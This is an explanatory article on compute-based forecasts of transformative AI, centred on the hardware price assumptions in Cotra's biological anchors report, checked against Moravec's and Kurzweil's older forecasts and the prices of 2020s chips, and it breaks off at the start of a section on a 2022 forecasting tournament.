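# Early compute-based forecasts of transformative AI and the hardware price trends of the 2020s

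## What is a compute-based forecast, and where does the price of hardware enter it?

A compute-based forecast estimates when AI will reach some level of ability by estimating when the computation needed to build such a system will become affordable. Most of that computation goes into training, in which developers run a model through an enormous number of examples and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters. Each adjustment requires arithmetic on specialised chips, which cost money. The forecaster estimates how much arithmetic the training will take and projects how much a developer could buy in each coming year. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the required amount, so cheaper hardware makes it earlier.

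The main forecast examined here is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It is known as the biological anchors report because Cotra estimated the computation needed from quantities in biology. Older forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and later models that reuse Cotra's structure, are included for comparison.

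### What the date refers to

Cotra's report is about "transformative AI", a term that Open Philanthropy already used. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition specifies the AI's effects but leaves open what the software looks like. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), Cotra quantified those effects as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every twenty-five.

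Cotra could not work out the computation required directly from a growth rate, so she forecast a proxy: the year in which a developer could afford the computation to train one "transformative model". This is a single model that would bring about that growth if many copies of it worked throughout the economy. She told Filan that transformative AI itself might come earlier, for instance if a collection of specialised models had the same effect first, or later, if the data and training environments were not ready when the money was. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay summary of her report, also raises the possibility of delay. A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters, and this last step could prove prohibitively hard.

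In its guide to Cotra's report, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, gives two reasons for focusing on computation that are relevant to hardware prices. First, computation has a standard unit, which data and ideas lack. Second, many of the methods behind the successes of modern AI were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more computation to run them. The guide also lists premises a reader may doubt, including that computation will remain the main bottleneck for decades.

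### The equation

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed. A training run takes a certain number of FLOP, and a faster chip completes them sooner.

The training requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with the methods of some base year. Cotra calculated most of her estimates by multiplying the FLOP a model uses per second of experience, the seconds of experience it needs before it gets useful feedback, and the number of such rounds of feedback in training. With invented figures, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of experience, 10⁵ seconds per round (a little over a day) and 10¹³ rounds give a requirement of 10³³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* instead estimates the requirement from scaling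 laws, the measured regularities that link a model's errors to its size and the amount of its training data. The rest of the calculation is much the same.

On the other side of the comparison stand three quantities. Money is what a developer will spend on the computation for one training run, in dollars corrected for inflation. FLOP per dollar is the number of operations that one dollar buys. The algorithmic gain is a pure number which records how far better methods have cut the computation needed since the base year; if today's methods need a tenth as much, the gain is 10. The forecast date is the first year in which

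money × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ training requirement.

Multiplying the money spent on a training run by FLOP per dollar gives the run's physical computation in FLOP, the same unit as the requirement. Multiplying that by the algorithmic gain gives "effective compute", the computation that would have been needed to get the same result with base-year methods. Epoch AI uses this approach. Cotra instead lowered the requirement each year as methods improved, which gives the same forecast year.

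Because the inputs multiply, a tenfold error in one has the same effect as a tenfold error in another, and two errors in opposite directions can cancel and leave a date that looks right. A forecast date alone is therefore poor evidence about the hardware assumption behind it. The division into inputs is also partly a convention. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the report, lists the length of training runs as a further yearly multiple, which Cotra had left out. A longer run is already counted if "money" means the rental bill for the run, but not if it means the cost of chips the developer owns, because running those chips for more months yields more computation for the same spending.

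Real forecasts give probabilities. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the training requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The chance that a transformative model is affordable by a given year is the share of that spread that lies below the computation available. Epoch AI also drew random values for the growth of the other inputs, ran the model many times, and counted the percentage of runs in which effective compute exceeded the requirement. Cotra used single values for some of those inputs, including the rate at which prices fall. Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who thought this made her model overconfident.

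### What one dollar buys

No shop sells FLOP, so the forecaster has to work out the price from the price of chips. The simplest way starts from rent. Cloud companies let out AI chips by the hour, and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ hourly price.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves. The data sheet gives the peak speed for a perfectly balanced workload. The appendix to *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that, in practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and ten chips working together do less than ten times the work of one. Cotra assumed a utilisation of about one third. At that utilisation, a hypothetical chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If it rents for $1.20 an hour, a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP.

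A developer who buys the chip spreads its price over its working life:

FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds of working life ÷ purchase price.

Suppose the same chip costs $12,000 to buy and runs for 30,000 hours, about three and a half years without a break. That comes to 40 cents an hour, so a dollar now seems to buy 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times as much as when the chip is rented. The rent is higher because it also covers electricity, cooling, buildings, staff and the owner's profit. Anyone who compares a starting value based on rents with a later one based on purchase prices will therefore find a threefold improvement even if the chip hasn't changed.

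A chip's working life is also a judgement. Epoch AI set it at 1.2 ÷ (*r* + 0.1) years, where *r* is the yearly growth in chip speed. This gives three years if speeds grow by 30% a year and twelve if they do not grow at all. The longer life partly offsets a slowdown in chip design, because each chip's price is spread over more years of use.

Many hardware trends track only price-performance, which is peak speed divided by purchase price, in FLOP/s per dollar. For the invented chip, that is about 8 × 10¹⁰. Price-performance is easy to compute from a data sheet and a price, but it leaves out working life, utilisation and running costs. It is a good proxy for FLOP per dollar only while those stay constant.

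Comparisons of hardware prices are further complicated by precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number, usually 32, 16, 8 or 4. Chips can process and move shorter numbers faster, so a hypothetical chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits might perform 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. If developers can train equally good models at 8 bits, computation has in effect become half as expensive. If they cannot, the higher speed listed on the data sheet brings no such saving. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* adjusts for precision by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. The hypothetical chip then scores 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations a second in both formats, so switching formats alone does not count as progress.

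### Halving times

Forecasters usually state the trend in prices as a halving time, the number of years the price of a fixed amount of computation takes to fall by half. FLOP per dollar doubles over the same period. If the halving time is *h* years, a dollar buys 2^(1/*h*) times as much computation as it did a year earlier. This is an increase of 0.301 ÷ *h* orders of magnitude per year, where 0.301 is the base-ten logarithm of 2.

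Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years thus means that computation gets cheaper by a factor of 1.32 each year, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. A halving time of 1.7 years, which is roughly what Epoch AI has measured for AI chips sold since 2023, means a yearly factor of 1.5, or 0.18 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 0.17 for the same data because of rounding. The gap is small over one year, but over ten years a 2.5-year halving time makes computation 16 times cheaper, while a 1.7-year halving time makes it 59 times cheaper.

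### A toy forecast

All the numbers that follow are invented. In year 0 a developer spends $10 million (10⁷) on a training run, and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the run contains 10²⁵ FLOP. The training requirement is 10³³ FLOP, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10⁸.

If spending doubles every 1.5 years, it adds 0.20 orders of magnitude a year. If better methods halve the compute requirement every three years, they add 0.10, and if the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that adds 0.12. The total is 0.42 a year, so closing a gap of eight orders of magnitude takes about 19 years. In year 19 the developer spends about $64 billion, a dollar buys about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the algorithmic gain is about 80. The product is about 10³³, which meets the original requirement, so the forecast date is year 19.

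Now change the halving time of the price and nothing else.

| Halving time of the price | Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude per year | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.00 | 0.30 | year 13.3 |
| 1.7 years | 1.50 | 0.18 | year 16.7 |
| 2.5 years | 1.32 | 0.12 | year 19.0 |
| 5 years | 1.15 | 0.06 | year 22.1 |
| Price never falls | 1.00 | 0 | year 26.6 |

Shortening the doubling time of FLOP per dollar from 2.5 years to 1.7 brings the date forward by a little over two years. This shift is modest for hardware progress that is almost 50% faster, because hardware supplied less than a third of the growth to begin with. An error of one order of magnitude in the training requirement would move the date slightly more, by 2.4 years, and Cotra's estimate of the requirement spanned 22 orders of magnitude. The starting price also matters. Calculating FLOP per dollar from the hypothetical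 chip's purchase price instead of its rental price would bring the date forward by 1.1 years.

Hardware prices affect the forecast more once another input stops growing. Spending cannot double forever, and *Transformative AI and Compute* describes how Cotra modelled all three inputs as growing steadily at first and then levelling off, with spending limited to a share of the largest country's economy. If the toy developer's budget stops growing at $10 billion, which it reaches in year 15, the forecast date is year 22.6 with a halving time of 2.5 years and year 18.0 with a halving time of 1.7 years. The difference is about four and a half years, roughly twice as large as when spending kept growing.

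In the extreme case, the price of hardware is the only thing in the forecast that changes over time. Cotra told Filan, roughly, that forecasters in the older tradition estimated the computing power of the human brain and asked when a machine that powerful would cost $1,000 or $10,000. They fixed the budget and set the target as a speed in FLOP/s, without allowing for the cost of training. If such a machine has to become 100,000 times cheaper, it is 42 years away if the price halves every 2.5 years and 28 years away if the price halves every 1.7 years.

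## Did the computers that Moravec and Kurzweil predicted arrive on time?

The computers Moravec predicted arrived on time, but Kurzweil's did not. Both men forecast when $1,000 would buy a machine as fast as the human brain, and by the late 1990s both expected computers at a given price to double in speed about once a year. Progress was slower than that. Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed was low enough that computers still reached it on time, whereas Kurzweil's estimates were 100 to 200 times higher.

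### The forecasts

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by starting with the retina, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. He calculated that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

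Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. While playing chess, Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had independently measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply.

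Ten years earlier, in *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec had scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10¹³. He repeated that estimate in *The Universal Robot* (1991). At the pace of the time, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. These dates imply that the price halves every year and a half. Looking back in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec gave the personal computer's price as $10,000.

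Moravec's dates also depended heavily on who he expected to pay for the computer. In 1974 he put the brain at 10¹² operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) still projected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". No such project came, so he based later forecasts on a supercomputer and then on a cheap personal computer. Between 1974 and 1998 his estimate of the brain's computing speed rose a hundredfold, while the amount he expected anyone to spend on a machine fell more than a millionfold. In 1998 he argued that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when millions of real people were available. AI companies have since spent far more than that on training single models.

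Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting the connections between neurons. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he describes a hundred trillion of them, all computing at once. At 200 calculations a second each, they perform 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, the figure in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He expected chips specialised for neural networks to reach this speed around 2020, and an ordinary $1,000 personal computer to reach it in 2025. A blog post, *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004), lists his later predictions that the computing power of one human brain would cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. The price would have to halve about every ten months to fall that far. Kurzweil predicted such a fast decline because he expected the rate of progress itself to increase.

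In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil reviewed several estimates of the brain's computing power, most of them between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and chose 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He again expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level around 2020, a date Computerwoche also gives in its list of his predictions.

| Forecast | Brain's operations per second | Derivation | Price | Halving time | Year |
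|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neurons | $10 million; $1,000 | About 1.5 years | Before 2010; by 2030 |
| Moravec 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | $1,000 | 1 year | Before 2030 |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Connections × 200 per second | $1,000 | 1 year | About 2020 |
| Kurzweil 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | The same | $1,000 | Under 1 year | 2023 |
| Kurzweil 2005 | 10¹⁶ | Several estimates, rounded up | $1,000 | About 1 year, shrinking | About 2020 |

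### Checking the hardware

The supercomputer Moravec predicted arrived early. He reports that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. The cheap machine he predicted was even further ahead of schedule. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card released in 2017 for $699, has a peak of about 1.1 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations a second, which meets his 1988 target 13 years early.

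Two later Nvidia cards can be used to test the other forecasts. The RTX 3090 came out in 2020 at $1,499, with listed peaks of 36 trillion operations a second at 32 bits, 142 trillion at 16 bits and 284 trillion at 8 bits. The RTX 5090 came out in January 2025 at $1,999, with listed peaks of 105, 419 and 838 trillion. The 16-bit figures halve if the chip keeps its running totals at 32 bits, as training usually requires. The table compares each forecast with the computing speed $1,000 buys at the relevant card's launch price.

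| Forecast for $1,000 | Card | At 32 bits | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988: 10¹³ by 2030 | 2020 | Met 2.4 times over | Met 9.5 times over | Met 19 times over |
| Moravec 1998: 10¹⁴ before 2030 | 2025 | Short by a factor of 1.9 | Met 2.1 times over | Met 4.2 times over |
| Kurzweil 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ by about 2020 | 2020 | Short by 840 | Short by 210 | Short by 106 |
| Kurzweil 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2023 | 2025 | Short by 380 | Short by 95 | Short by 48 |
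| Kurzweil 2005: 10¹⁶ by about 2020 | 2020 | Short by 420 | Short by 106 | Short by 53 |

Moravec's 1998 forecast is the only one whose result depends on numerical precision. The 2025 card falls slightly short of the target at 32 bits, with five years left before the forecast's deadline, and meets it at 16 bits. Adjusting for inflation would close the gap even at 32 bits, since $1,999 in 2025 had about the purchasing power of $1,000 in 1998, but a graphics card also needs a computer around it, which adds to the price. Data-centre chips do slightly worse than gaming cards. At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second per dollar at the end of 2025, $1,000 buys about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16 bits, just under the target, or 1.75 × 10¹⁴ at 8 bits.

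The fair precision to use depends on what each man was counting. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec's example of one instruction is adding two ten-digit numbers. Numbers of that size take about 33 bits, so 32-bit speed is the natural comparison for him. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also charts 32-bit speed, but notes that AI training usually runs faster at lower precision. Kurzweil was counting signals crossing single connections, which are much simpler events, so 8 or even 4 bits might be enough.

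Kurzweil's forecast falls short even on the most generous count. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations a second for the RTX 5090, a figure that uses 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half of them because they are zeros. Even then, the whole $1,999 card reaches only a third of 10¹⁶. Kurzweil updated his own price chart in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and has given its recent points as 130 billion calculations a second per dollar for a Google machine and half a trillion for an Nvidia chip. For $1,000, that makes 1.3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁴, which are 77 and 20 times less than he had expected by 2020.

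The main reason is the growth rate. According to Moravec, a new $1,600 laptop in the late 1990s ran at a little over 500 MIPS. From that laptop to the 2025 card, 32-bit speed per dollar rose about 170,000 times, doubling every year and a half. The comparison is rough, because a graphics card reaches its peak only on work that splits into thousands of identical pieces. With yearly doubling, Moravec's 10¹⁴ would have arrived around 2017, but he had allowed until 2030. Kurzweil had left no such margin, so at one doubling every year and a half, his 2005 forecast is about nine years late counting 8-bit operations and thirteen years late counting 32-bit ones.

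Moravec's forecast was much less accurate for memory. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes, and expected computers to continue to have roughly one megabyte of memory per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of the amount he allowed for the brain.

### Running a brain and training one

Moravec and Kurzweil both thought matching human intelligence would take more than fast hardware. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* predicts that machines will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected the hardware to be cheap. Kurzweil expected a gap of about ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he wrote that understanding the brain's software was "even more critical" than the hardware.

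Their dates also left out training. A finished model needs only a certain speed to run, but training it first takes a large total amount of computation, measured in FLOP. Alexander (2022) illustrates the difference in *Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra assumed that a human-level model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run. A Japanese supercomputer could already do 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, enough to run ten such models, but one of Cotra's middle estimates for training the model was 10³³ FLOP. A machine just fast enough to run the model would need 10¹⁷ seconds, or about three billion years, to train it. Alexander estimated that the training would cost ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices.

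Moravec did consider training. In his 1998 paper he imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one in each robot, learning from large sets of examples. The makers would then copy the results into every robot they sold. But he based his date on the price of the robot's computer. By his figures the factory machine would perform 10¹⁷ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year, some 300 million times less than 10³³. His $1,000 benchmark is relevant to whether copies of a finished system would be cheaper than human workers, but it leaves out the cost of training the original.

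### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Cotra's report adds the compute needed for training, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, thought this correction missed the underlying mistake. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he imagines arguing with Moravec in 1988, then with later forecasters, and finally with Open Philanthropy. Each new forecaster has corrected the previous one's error and trusts the new estimate.

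In Yudkowsky's view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses, but engineers will build something different. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, he notes, but nobody would date AI to the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because everybody knows that brains and chips use energy differently. He argues that they use computation differently too, and that comparing their computation seems informative only because people know less about that difference.

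Moravec is Yudkowsky's main historical example. Yudkowsky grants that a supercomputer capable of 10¹³ operations a second arrived when Moravec predicted (he says 2008, though the Virginia Tech machine was earlier), and notes that human-level AI did not follow in 2010. This is somewhat unfair to Moravec. The 2010 date in *Mind Children* is for the hardware in a $10 million machine, and elsewhere in the book he puts human equivalence 40 years away, which would be 2028. He also doubted that anyone would use supercomputers to build human-level AI. The example shows that brain-scale hardware is not enough to produce such AI, but not that a forecast of AI for around 2030 has failed.

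Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended Moravec's record in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He accepted Yudkowsky's reading that Moravec had forecast AI for 2010 to 2020, but still called the forecast impressive for 1988, when most people thought such machines were nowhere close. Karnofsky's own median forecast was then around 2060. Moravec's forecast looks better the earlier AI arrives, so anyone who expects AI sooner than Karnofsky did, including Yudkowsky, should be even more impressed.

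He also answered the comparison with 20 watts. He would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, and if machines had begun to show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses. He thought computation came much closer to meeting those conditions. He added that Cotra's estimate was closer to a loose upper limit than a precise date, because researchers might find a cheaper route than the very expensive one she priced.

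The upper limit holds only if the expensive route works, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. This part of his case has held up worst. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had replaced the one Cotra assumed. It also credited Yudkowsky with expecting AI before 2050, whether through deep learning or through something that overtook it.

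Alexander found both sides partly convincing in 2022. He illustrated Yudkowsky's side with an imaginary Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space, extrapolates the growth of ships to the size of the Moon, and predicts spaceships for 2052. A comment by the researcher Carl Shulman kept him from dismissing Cotra's report. Shulman argued that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough computation to experiment with.

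Moravec had made a similar argument in 1998. The computers available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, and he blamed this for three decades of slow progress. In an exchange about the paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the computer the median researcher has, one shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest.

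Chess offers some evidence on how much hardware contributes. Alexander quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who estimated how much less spending on computation it would have taken to win the 1995 computer chess championship with later technology. Modern software would have cut the spending by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by far more than 1,000, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But Christiano found that software mattered more for playing at the level of 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach that level on any amount of hardware.

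## What did the 2020 biological anchors report predict about hardware prices, and why?

Cotra predicted that one dollar would buy about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years after that. Five years contain two halvings, so her forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Before any levelling off,

FLOP per dollar = 10¹⁷ × 2^((year − 2020) ÷ 2.5).

Cotra capped the figure at 10²⁴. Even if prices kept falling at the full rate, the figure would not reach that cap until about 2078, so the forecast for the next few decades depends almost entirely on the starting figure and the halving time. In August 2022 she raised the starting figure almost tenfold and left the halving time unchanged.

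### The starting figure

Cotra based her estimate of FLOP per dollar on the cost of renting a single chip, the V100, which Nvidia announced in 2017 for data centres. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes her later account, which gives a rent of about $1 an hour and a utilisation of about one third. The V100's peak speed at 16 bits is about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At one-third utilisation it performs 4.2 × 10¹³ a second, so an hour's rent of $1 buys 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra's figure of 10¹⁷ rounds this to the nearest power of ten, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress at her halving time.

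The rental price is less certain than the chip's speed. Cloudmaven's *Compute power in the cloud*, an undated guide, lists V100s at about $3 an hour on demand from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It lists "preemptible" machines, which the cloud company may take back at any moment, at 61 to 93 cents. Cotra's $1 was near the cheap end of this range. With the same utilisation, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at the on-demand price and 2.5 × 10¹⁷ at the cheapest preemptible one. This fivefold difference for the same chip equals almost six years of falling prices at Cotra's rate.

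### The halving time

Cotra arrived at a doubling time of 2.5 years by weighing a slow recent trend against a faster old one. She estimated that FLOP per dollar had doubled every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018. Until the mid-2000s it had roughly followed Moore's law, which she took to mean a doubling every one to two years. (Strictly, Moore's law describes transistors per chip, not the price of computation.) Other things being equal, she trusted the recent data more, and thought the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing.

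Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) attributes a figure of 3.5 years for the recent trend to the Median Group, whose dataset covers 223 Nvidia and AMD graphics chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. But the recent trend depended heavily on the kind of arithmetic measured. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), published six months before Cotra posted her report, estimated that the price of peak speed took 17 years to fall tenfold for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add" operations, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Those are halving times of 5.1, 3.0 and 1.5 years.

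Neural networks mostly multiply and add numbers, so the fastest of these trends was arguably the relevant one for AI. But part of that trend was a one-time gain from circuits that Nvidia had added to its chips for this operation. The report's figure of 2.5 years fell between 1.5 and 3.0 years, so it was not an obviously optimistic choice.

Cotra gave the older trend some weight because it had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change in the underlying technology. Her forecast ran to 2100, and she thought it made no sense to extrapolate ten years of slow progress over a period several times as long.

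Barnett thought this a weak argument. He attributed the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors need proportionally less power, which had let manufacturers raise clock speeds without overheating the chip. He also pointed to a similar slowdown among the world's fastest supercomputers. After a decade of slower progress, he found it hard to imagine that engineers would suddenly discover a much faster route. He gave a 20% chance that the trend would clearly speed up within 20 years and hold its new pace for another 30, and so about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. The disagreement matters because, starting from the same price in 2020, a halving time of 2.5 years makes computation eleven times cheaper by 2050 than a halving time of 3.5 years does.

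Barnett's explanation fits ordinary processors better than AI chips. By his own account, the end of Dennard scaling mostly slowed programs that run one step after another, while training a neural network splits into thousands of calculations that run side by side. A reader replied to Barnett that the price of computation in general might halve every 3.5 years while the price for large AI training runs fell faster, at least for a decade or so, because of specialised chips, better networking and numbers stored in fewer bits.

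Cotra's third reason was Nvidia's new A100 chip, which came out while she was still working on the report. AIwire's *Nvidia Launches Ampere GPU with Up to 20X the AI Performance* (2020) dates its launch to 14 May 2020. A technical adviser told her that the A100 was substantially more powerful than its predecessor, the V100. She thought this could fit a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5 years.

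The improvement that mattered for Cotra's estimate was much smaller than the twentyfold gain in AIwire's headline. NVIDIA attributed a tenfold gain on 32-bit data to a new number format, and a further doubling to a feature that exploits zeros in the model. Cotra later put the A100's advantage at two to three times per dollar. Over the three years between the two announcements, that amounts to a doubling every 1.9 to 3 years, which roughly agrees with what she inferred from her adviser. Barnett called this argument "particularly weak", and a single pair of chips is thin support for a trend meant to last half a century. Alexander was more sympathetic, writing in *Biological Anchors* two years later, after some new chips had come out, that her prediction of a return to the faster trend was "looking pretty good".

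### Gains from specialised chips

Cotra also expected a one-time, roughly sixfold improvement within five to ten years, as manufacturers designed chips specifically for deep learning. She multiplied two savings to get this estimate.

The larger saving, a factor of about three, would come from communication, meaning moving numbers around rather than calculating with them. Communication made up roughly 70–80% of the cost of a GPU, according to the passage that Hadshar quotes. Christiano had told Cotra that AI chips were already shifting the balance towards arithmetic, and chips with memory closer to the arithmetic circuits could shift it further. A factor of three is slightly generous on Cotra's own figures. Cutting the cost of communication to that of arithmetic would reduce the total by a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5, so reaching three would require communication to become cheaper than arithmetic.

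The other saving, a factor of about two, would come from using 8-bit numbers in place of 16-bit ones.

Cotra's forecast required computation to become 16 times cheaper between 2020 and 2030. If specialisation made it six times cheaper by then, all other improvements together had to make it only 2.7 times cheaper. Her forecast for the 2020s therefore depended little on better transistors, which makes it less vulnerable to the slowdown that worried Barnett.

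In an appendix, Cotra extended the list to about 20 years. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises the gains she thought possible:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer period | 2 |
| Economies of scale, further specialisation and optimisation | 2 |
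| All together | 144 |

A halving time of 2.5 years would make computation 256 times cheaper over 20 years. A factor of 144 corresponds to a halving time of 2.8 years, so the itemised gains fall slightly short of justifying Cotra's trend. The gains are also not independent. A chipmaker can spread its research costs over more years only if it replaces its designs less often, and buyers keep old chips for longer only if the new ones are not much better. Because of those two doublings, chips can still get cheaper if they stop getting much faster. Cotra also thought there was a substantial chance of unforeseen improvements or of a move to a different kind of hardware. She considered optical computing, which uses light, a nearer prospect than quantum computers or three-dimensional circuits.

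Cotra had little confidence in these estimates. When she released the report in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described its estimates as "very much in flux". She singled out the hardware prices as the forecasts most likely to be "knowably mistaken". She meant that someone could easily improve them, because people in the semiconductor industry regularly wrote detailed forecasts of hardware costs, and she had neither read those nor interviewed a hardware expert. The hardware prices were not the most uncertain numbers in the report, since most of her other estimates had far wider ranges. She considered her price forecast most solid up to about 2040 and much less certain after that.

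### The correction of August 2022

Two years later, Cotra concluded that 10¹⁷ had been too low a figure even for 2020. She revised each of its three ingredients.

| Ingredient | In 2020 | In August 2022 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | V100 | A100, two to three times more powerful per dollar | 2.5 |
| Price | About $1 an hour | Two to three times less for big companies | 2.5 |
| Utilisation | About one third | About one half | 1.5 |

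The combined correction is a factor of 9.4, which raises the starting figure to 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. After two doublings, the figure for 2025 is 3.8 × 10¹⁸. At the price halving time Cotra assumed, a 9.4-fold improvement would take about eight years.

Cotra treated the A100 as a reason to expect prices to fall faster in her 2020 report, and as a reason to start from a lower price in 2022. In 2022 she recalled the chip coming out just after her report, although Nvidia had launched it four months earlier. By then she thought the V100 figure was a better estimate for 2018 or 2019. If prices halve every 2.5 years, computation gets 1.7 times cheaper between 2018 and 2020, so much of the first factor is ordinary progress that she had left out by using an old chip.

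The change in utilisation also reflects progress since 2020 more than a correction to the 2020 figure. Cotra wrote that one third matched what developers were achieving when she wrote the report, and that they had done better since. She could have counted this as two years of unusually fast progress. Adding it to the starting figure instead avoids projecting the gain forwards, which makes sense because utilisation cannot exceed 100% and so can at most double from one half.

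The discount for large buyers is the hardest factor to check because their contracts are private. It lowers Cotra's price for a V100 from $1 an hour to between 33 and 50 cents, which is below even the cheapest preemptible rate that Cloudmaven lists and closer to the cost of owning a chip than of renting one. That may well be the right price for a company like Google, which runs its own data centres, but it makes the corrected forecast look too optimistic compared with public rental prices.

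Cotra kept the halving time at 2.5 years because she understood that it had roughly held, though she had not looked into it deeply. She thought growing demand for AI might draw more investment into hardware research and speed up progress, but she treated that as a separate change to her views. The higher starting figure was the last of seven reasons she gave, in rough order of importance, for moving her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

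### The forecasting tournament

Another set of price forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Eighty were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and 89 were experts on topics related to existential risk. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until the end of October.

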